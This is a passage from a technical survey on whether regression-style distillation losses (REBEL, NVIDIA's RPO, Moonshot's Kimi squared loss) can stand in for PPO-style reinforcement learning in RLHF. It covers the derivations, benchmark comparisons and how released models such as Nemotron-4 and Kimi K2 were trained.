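The win rates differ by nearly 15 points, five times REBEL's lead over PPO, while $J$ varies by only 0.14. A larger divergence offset most of the extra reward at $\eta=1$. PPO used settings from an existing implementation, so a similar search over PPO's settings could have eliminated or reversed REBEL's lead.

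With a policy of 6.9 billion parameters, the win rates were 78.1% for REBEL and 68.4% for DPO. Gao and colleagues took the win rates for PPO (77.6%), RLOO with four samples per prompt (77.9%) and RLOO with two (74.2%) from other groups' papers. REBEL's result varied by 1.7 points between seeds, so it is level with PPO and four-sample RLOO. The results for this size don't include a reward or a divergence, so $J$ can't be compared.

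REBEL's clearer advantage is its computational efficiency. Gao and colleagues measured time and peak memory on 100 batches of 512 prompts with the 2.8B model. REBEL was faster than PPO and used less memory because it has no value network to train. It was also faster and used less memory than four-sample RLOO, because it generates two responses per prompt instead of four. Two-sample RLOO used about as much time and memory as REBEL. DPO used less of both than all of these methods but had the lowest win rates.

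### REBEL on Llama 3

Gao and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with REBEL, but compared it only with DPO. They sampled five responses to each prompt from the model and used the reward model ArmoRM to select the best and worst. In the first round, REBEL and DPO trained on the same pairs, so the comparison is between training on reward scores and training on preference labels, not between distillation and reinforcement learning.

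After one round, REBEL won 48.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, against 44.9% for DPO and 22.9% for the original model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, REBEL and DPO were almost equal, at 34.5% and 34.0%. Two more rounds raised REBEL's AlpacaEval score to 49.7% but lowered its Arena-Hard score to 30.0%, which Gao and colleagues suspect happened because the model had overfitted the training prompts. REBEL's small lead over DPO is also hard to reconcile with the later, larger test by Matrenok and colleagues, in which the same offline loss did no better.

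The settings for this experiment were far from the RLHF objective. In the first round, $\eta$ was one million, which corresponds to $\beta=0.000001$, and there was no extra penalty for moving away from the original model. To fit a score difference of 0.04 between two responses, the policy would have to change their relative log-probability by 40,000, which no short run comes near. In effect, the loss pushed the log-probabilities of the two responses apart, with a force proportional to their score difference, until training ended. The results are evidence that score differences can be useful as weights, but they provide little evidence about fitting them exactly.

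### Distillation as the reinforcement learning stage

Shi and colleagues also used distillation in place of reinforcement learning while studying other questions. In their GPT-2 experiments, they avoided PPO for stability and trained the models labelled RLHF by minimising the squared distillation loss on pairs from the current policy. Their comparisons of RLHF with online DPO, described in the section on scores and labels, are therefore between online distillation and online DPO.

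The substitution is reasonable because of the gradient identity for newly sampled pairs. But there was no PPO run for comparison, and Shi and colleagues say they had not tuned their settings extensively.

They also trained with the rewards multiplied by 0.4, 1 and 4, using the exact reward and the full policy. Distillation's advantage over online DPO grew with the multiplier. They attribute this to online DPO's loss, which approximates $J$ only when the policy's reward differences are close to the true ones, with an error that grows as the rewards get larger. The squared loss has no such error because its on-policy gradient is proportional to the gradient of $J$ at every reward scale.

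### Speed and accuracy on reasoning tasks

Since 2025, several groups have compared regression losses with PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss from work on generative flow networks, which learn to sample in proportion to a given score. This loss equals the group form of the distillation loss divided by $\beta^2$.

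Because this loss doesn't require responses from the current policy, the system can generate responses and train at the same time. On a machine with 16 GPUs, 15 would generate responses continuously and put them in a shared store, while the last one trained the policy on samples from the store. The copies that generate responses receive new weights only occasionally. Standard PPO alternates between generating and training, so some of its hardware sits idle.

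Bartoldson and colleagues report training at least four times as fast, with equal or better performance, on tasks that included school mathematics and summarisation. On the mathematics problems, all the methods started from a one-billion-parameter model that already solved 40.3% of them, and ran on four A100 GPUs or similar hardware. The figures for PPO, RLOO and DPO came from two earlier papers, so differences in tuning and software could account for part of the gap. Much of the speedup also comes from generating and training at the same time. The regression loss makes this easier, but an asynchronous version of PPO would be a fairer comparison.

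*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) fits single responses instead of groups, using an estimate of the highest achievable value of $J$ for each prompt, $\beta\log Z(x)$. Compared with PPO and GRPO, the method reached similar accuracy in half the time, used less memory and ended with a smaller KL divergence. The smaller divergence matters most for whether distillation can replace reinforcement learning, because when accuracy is the reward, equal accuracy at a smaller divergence means a higher $J$ for any $\beta$.

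The gains over GRPO that Zhang and colleagues reported for GVPO are weaker evidence on this point. They compared accuracy, and their reference policy changed at every step, so the runs did not test the RLHF objective with a fixed reference. They also used tasks with checkable answers, which avoid the problem that ruined NVIDIA's runs with a learned reward. They give this as a reason for choosing those tasks, but success on them doesn't show how a method behaves when the reward model is wrong.

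### What a fair test would measure

A test of whether distillation can replace reinforcement learning should give both methods the same reference policy, prompts, reward model and $\beta$. The main result should be $J$ on new prompts, since that is the quantity both methods are supposed to maximise. By the identity in the background section, a difference in $J$ also shows which policy is closer to the RLHF optimum:

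$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi^*)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi^*)\big].$$

In the 2.8B summarisation runs, for instance, PPO's lead of 0.02 at $\beta=0.05$ would mean that its policy's divergence from the optimum was 0.4 lower than REBEL's. The win rates, which favoured REBEL by 2.8 points, do not reflect this difference.

The trained policy has to generate the responses for this measurement, at the temperature assumed in the objective. A low loss on an offline dataset cannot replace it, as shown in the section on the proof.

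*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) is a good model for such a test, although its method learns token values and is not a form of distillation. The paper compares the method with PPO on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, and plots the full RLHF reward, including the penalty, throughout training. It also repeats training with different penalty strengths and plots the final reward against the final divergence. The two methods performed about equally, and most of the visible differences came from random variation between runs, so comparing a single run of each could easily have made one method look better.

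Another option is to compare rewards at equal divergence. *GOPO* (2026), which compares a method based on ranked rewards with GRPO, uses 500 training steps of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to set a KL budget. Larger models then train until they reach the same budget, which takes about half as many steps. As written, the stopping rule measures only the GOPO policy. To compare distillation with PPO, one would apply the rule to each method separately, since either method may reach the budget much sooner than the other.

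If distillation and reinforcement learning get equal results, both could be good or both could be poor. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* estimates the highest reward that any policy could reach at a given divergence by reweighting samples drawn from the model before training. A few thousand samples per prompt are enough for the range it studies. PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well below this limit at every divergence tested, while sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to it. Matching PPO is therefore a fairly low standard, and a distillation method could clearly beat PPO without coming near the limit.

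This estimate, like the similar one by Ziegler and colleagues, works only close to the reference policy. Reweighting $n$ samples cannot represent a divergence larger than $\log n$, which is 9.2 for 10,000 samples. Gao and colleagues' PPO and REBEL policies ended at divergences between 27 and 33, and representing a divergence of 29 would take about four trillion samples per prompt. A test at a larger $\beta$, where the optimum is closer to the reference policy, could compare both methods with the true limit.

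Both methods should get the same compute budget and number of tuning runs, and each should be run with several random seeds. For offline distillation, the budget should include the compute used to generate and score the pairs. Results under an independent judge should be reported separately, because a method that achieves a higher $J$ can produce worse text if the reward model is wrong. Gao and colleagues meet many of these conditions for online distillation. For offline distillation from a learned reward model, the closest experiment is Mao and colleagues' comparison with PPO, which has the weaknesses described in the last section.

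## Use in released models

NVIDIA and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have trained released models by fitting changes in log-probability to rewards, and both have published their formulas. Companies that don't release their weights disclose little about their training losses, so the public evidence comes mainly from developers of open models. Those developers usually change the data and the starting model along with the loss, which makes it hard to tell how much the loss contributed.

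### Nemotron-4 340B

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how NVIDIA trained the chat version of its 340-billion-parameter model. The team used supervised fine-tuning, first on code and then on general tasks. They then ran DPO on 160,000 preference pairs, followed by three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs.

NVIDIA's team found two problems with DPO. As training widened the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses, both became less likely, even when the preferred one was good. Long runs also overfitted, so a gain on one benchmark usually came with a loss on another. The team attributed these problems to DPO ignoring how much better the preferred response was, which led the model to "unlearn" rejected responses that were only slightly worse.

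The margins were already available because most of the pairs were synthetic, and a 340-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples, had scored both responses to decide which was better. RPO used these scores directly, with the Bernoulli distance and the reward scale $\eta$ fixed at 1. If the rejected response scores 0.2 points lower, RPO trains the policy's implicit rewards to give the preferred response a 55% chance of winning, whereas DPO's target is 100%.

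RPO, like DPO, fits only the difference between the two responses, so both can become less likely even with a finite gap. For this reason, NVIDIA had combined DPO with a supervised loss on the preferred responses. It kept this loss in RPO with a weight of $10^{-5}$, the lowest value it had tried with DPO.

The table shows the model's scores after each stage. MT-Bench rates conversations out of 10. The other columns are percentages for school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and following explicit instructions (IFEval, counting only prompts where the model met every instruction).

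| Stage | MT-Bench | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.99 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 7.90 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| RPO, round 1 | 8.21 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| RPO, round 2 | 8.31 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| RPO, round 3 | 8.22 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The later changes on HumanEval are small in absolute terms, since the benchmark has only 164 problems and the round 2 drop is four of them.

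The 16.5-point gain on IFEval is too large to credit to the loss without a control, and there is no comparison with a further round of DPO on the same 300,000 pairs. RPO started from the DPO model and used nearly twice as many pairs as DPO had, with a looser quality filter on the preferred responses. NVIDIA's preference data also included instruction-following prompts whose answers a program had checked, which is close to what IFEval measures. When Sun and colleagues later compared the two losses on smaller models, offline RPO with the equivalent distance for several responses performed about as well as DPO, so the data probably explain much of the gain.

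The procedure also had a different target from ordinary RLHF. The first round used the DPO model as its reference policy, and each later round used the model from the previous round. As with REBEL, three converged rounds at $\beta$ would be equivalent to one at $\beta/3$, starting from the DPO model. Whether training came close to the resulting policy depends on $\beta$, which NVIDIA tuned between 0.001 and 1. At 0.001, a reward gap of one point requires a change of 1,000 in relative log-probability, which a short run with a small learning rate would not reach.

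### The squared loss in Kimi k1.5 and K2

In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) derived a regression loss for Moonshot's reasoning model from the same closed form as the distillation loss. They start with the RLHF objective but replace $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with the previous policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, in the KL penalty, and therefore also in the optimum and $Z(x)$. They estimate the unknown $\beta\log Z(x)$, which distillation cancels, and fit each response separately.

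They give two estimates, both computed from $K$ responses that the previous policy wrote for the same prompt. The first replaces the average in the definition of $Z$ with an average over the samples, giving $\beta\log\big(\tfrac1K\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}\big)$. The second is simply the mean reward $\bar r$, which approaches the true value as $\beta$ grows. Moonshot used the mean reward again for its trillion-parameter model K2, where the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the loss for a prompt as

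$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Kimi}}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(r_i-\bar r-\beta\ell_i\big)^2,\qquad \ell_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

(The Kimi papers write $\tau$ for $\beta$.)

The mean reward is a poor estimate of $\beta\log Z$ when $\beta$ is small. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the previous policy is right 10% of the time. At $\beta=10$, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.105, close to the mean reward of 0.1. At $\beta=0.1$, it is 0.77, while the mean is still 0.1. But estimating it by averaging $\exp(r/\beta)$ over samples, where $r$ is the reward, is noisy at $\beta=0.1$. With eight samples, 43% of groups contain no correct answer and give an estimate of 0, while groups with one correct answer give 0.79.

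To compare the Kimi loss with the pairwise one, let $e_i=r_i-\beta\ell_i$ be the residual of response $i$, with $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ as the reference policy. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Kimi}}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(e_i-\bar e)^2+\beta^2\,\bar\ell^{\,2}.$$

The first term is the variance of the residuals, which is the group form of the distillation loss. The second term penalises any change in the average log-probability of the sampled responses. The pairwise loss has no such term, so the whole group can become less likely, as NVIDIA saw with DPO.

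At the start of a round $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, every $\ell_i$ is zero and the second term has no gradient. The first step is therefore identical under both losses:

$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Kimi}}=-\frac{2\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Du and colleagues point out that this is a policy gradient with the mean reward as baseline. Later steps on the same responses differ from an ordinary policy gradient because the samples come from the old policy and a squared log-ratio acts as the penalty.

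### How the mean reward changes the optimum

With unlimited samples, $-\bar\ell$ becomes the forward KL divergence $D=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The RLHF optimum for the round makes the variance zero but leaves $\beta^2D^2$, so a policy closer to the old one has a lower total loss. Writing $w=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and setting the derivatives to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to one, gives

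$$r(x,y)-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}[r]=\beta\log w+\beta D\,w.$$

The term in $w$ indicates a chi-squared penalty, like the one Huang and colleagues added to the KL penalty to limit over-optimisation. Xu, Lu and colleagues identified this mixture of penalties in Moonshot's method. In Moonshot's version, the weight of the chi-squared penalty equals $\beta D$ rather than being chosen, so it grows with the distance the policy has to move.

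The effect is greatest when the old policy rarely succeeds. The table assumes rewards of 0 and 1, $\beta=0.1$, unlimited samples and an exact fit.

| Success rate before the round | RLHF optimum | Optimum with the mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 26% |
| 10% | 99.96% | 75% |
| 50% | 99.995% | 99.7% |

The reason for the caution can be seen in a group of eight answers, one of them correct. With the sampled estimate of $Z$, the target makes the correct answer 8 times as likely and each wrong answer about 2,750 times less likely. With the mean reward, the target makes the correct answer 6,300 times as likely but lowers each wrong answer only to 29% of its old probability. Because wrong answers hold most of the probability at this stage, using the mean reward changes the policy much less overall.

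Xu and colleagues argue in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) that this caution makes the method more robust to errors from small samples. In their experiments on mathematics problems, the mean-reward loss performed better and made training faster and more stable. These results are direct evidence for the approximation, though they come from outside Moonshot's own pipeline.

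The caution applies only within each round. As in REBEL, the reference model is updated along with the policy, so nothing fixes how far the final policy ends up from the original model.

### What surrounded the loss in K2

Moonshot used programs or reference answers to set K2's rewards for mathematics, code and many instruction-following tasks. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, K2 acted as its own critic, comparing its responses in pairs against written rubrics to rank them. Moonshot kept updating the critic during training, using tasks with checkable answers to keep its judgements accurate. The distillation theorem assumes a fixed score for each response, but K2's scores for open-ended responses could change as the critic was updated, and each response's rank also depended on the others in its group.

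Moonshot also penalised responses that exceeded a token budget, added a supervised loss on hand-picked examples to prevent forgetting, and lowered the sampling temperature as training progressed. It paused very long responses and resumed them in the next round, so one response could contain text from more than one version of the model.

On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. This shows that a squared loss on rewards can be part of a successful pipeline at a trillion parameters. Moonshot's benchmark tables can't show whether PPO or GRPO would have done better in the same pipeline, because they compare K2 with other companies' models, which also differ in pretraining data, size and many other ways.

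### The move to token-level clipping

Moonshot changed the loss for its next model. In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the objective no longer fits the log-probability of a whole response to its reward. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the ratio of the new to the old probability of token $t$ in response $i$, and $N$ the total number of tokens. Training maximises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_t\Big[\mathrm{Clip}(\rho_{i,t})\,(r_i-\bar r)-\beta\,(\log\rho_{i,t})^2\Big].$$

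The first part is a policy gradient that excludes any token whose log-ratio is outside a fixed interval. PPO's clipping depends on the sign of the advantage, but this rule does not. The second part keeps a squared penalty but sums the squares of the token log-ratios instead of squaring their sum. If all 500 tokens of a response become 1% more likely, the old form gives about 25 and the new one about 0.05. The new objective has no target for a response's total log-probability, so the equivalence theorem no longer applies.

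Moonshot used clipping to keep training stable and found it essential for long tasks with many tool calls. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which adds to the gap between the old and new policies. These differences add up in a loss computed on whole responses. If the log-probabilities differ by 0.001 per token in the same direction, the log-ratio of a 10,000-token response is off by 10. At $\beta=0.1$, that error is as large as the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer.

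Controlled tests support limiting token ratios, though they did not test this particular loss. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways of correcting the mismatch on a small Qwen model, with three seeds each. Methods that bounded each token's correction reached training rewards between 0.859 and 0.867, and their gradient norms never exceeded 4. The exact, unbounded correction reached 0.829, and its gradient norm peaked at about 70. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), clipping token log-ratios at ±0.05 raised the reward of a 1.7-billion-parameter model early in training, but the difference shrank later, and the comparison used one seed. Both papers' results are for reward during training, which can rise without a matching gain on new problems.

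Moonshot also used reinforcement learning to train its newest large model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3* (2026), on general, coding and agentic tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, this produced nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, which Moonshot then distilled into a single model. This differs from reward-model distillation because the final model learns from other policies, which Moonshot had already trained on rewards with reinforcement learning.

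The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a PPO-style clipped objective for agents that operate computers. Each attempt at a task gets one score at the end, and all its tokens share the resulting advantage. An attempt can last so long that several versions of the policy generate parts of it, so the training system records which version generated each part and uses that version's probabilities in the ratios. The developers describe the update as an approximation under these conditions. A regression on whole attempts could use the same recorded probabilities, but its reference policy would then consist of different models for different parts of an attempt, and the optimum would not be defined relative to any single model.
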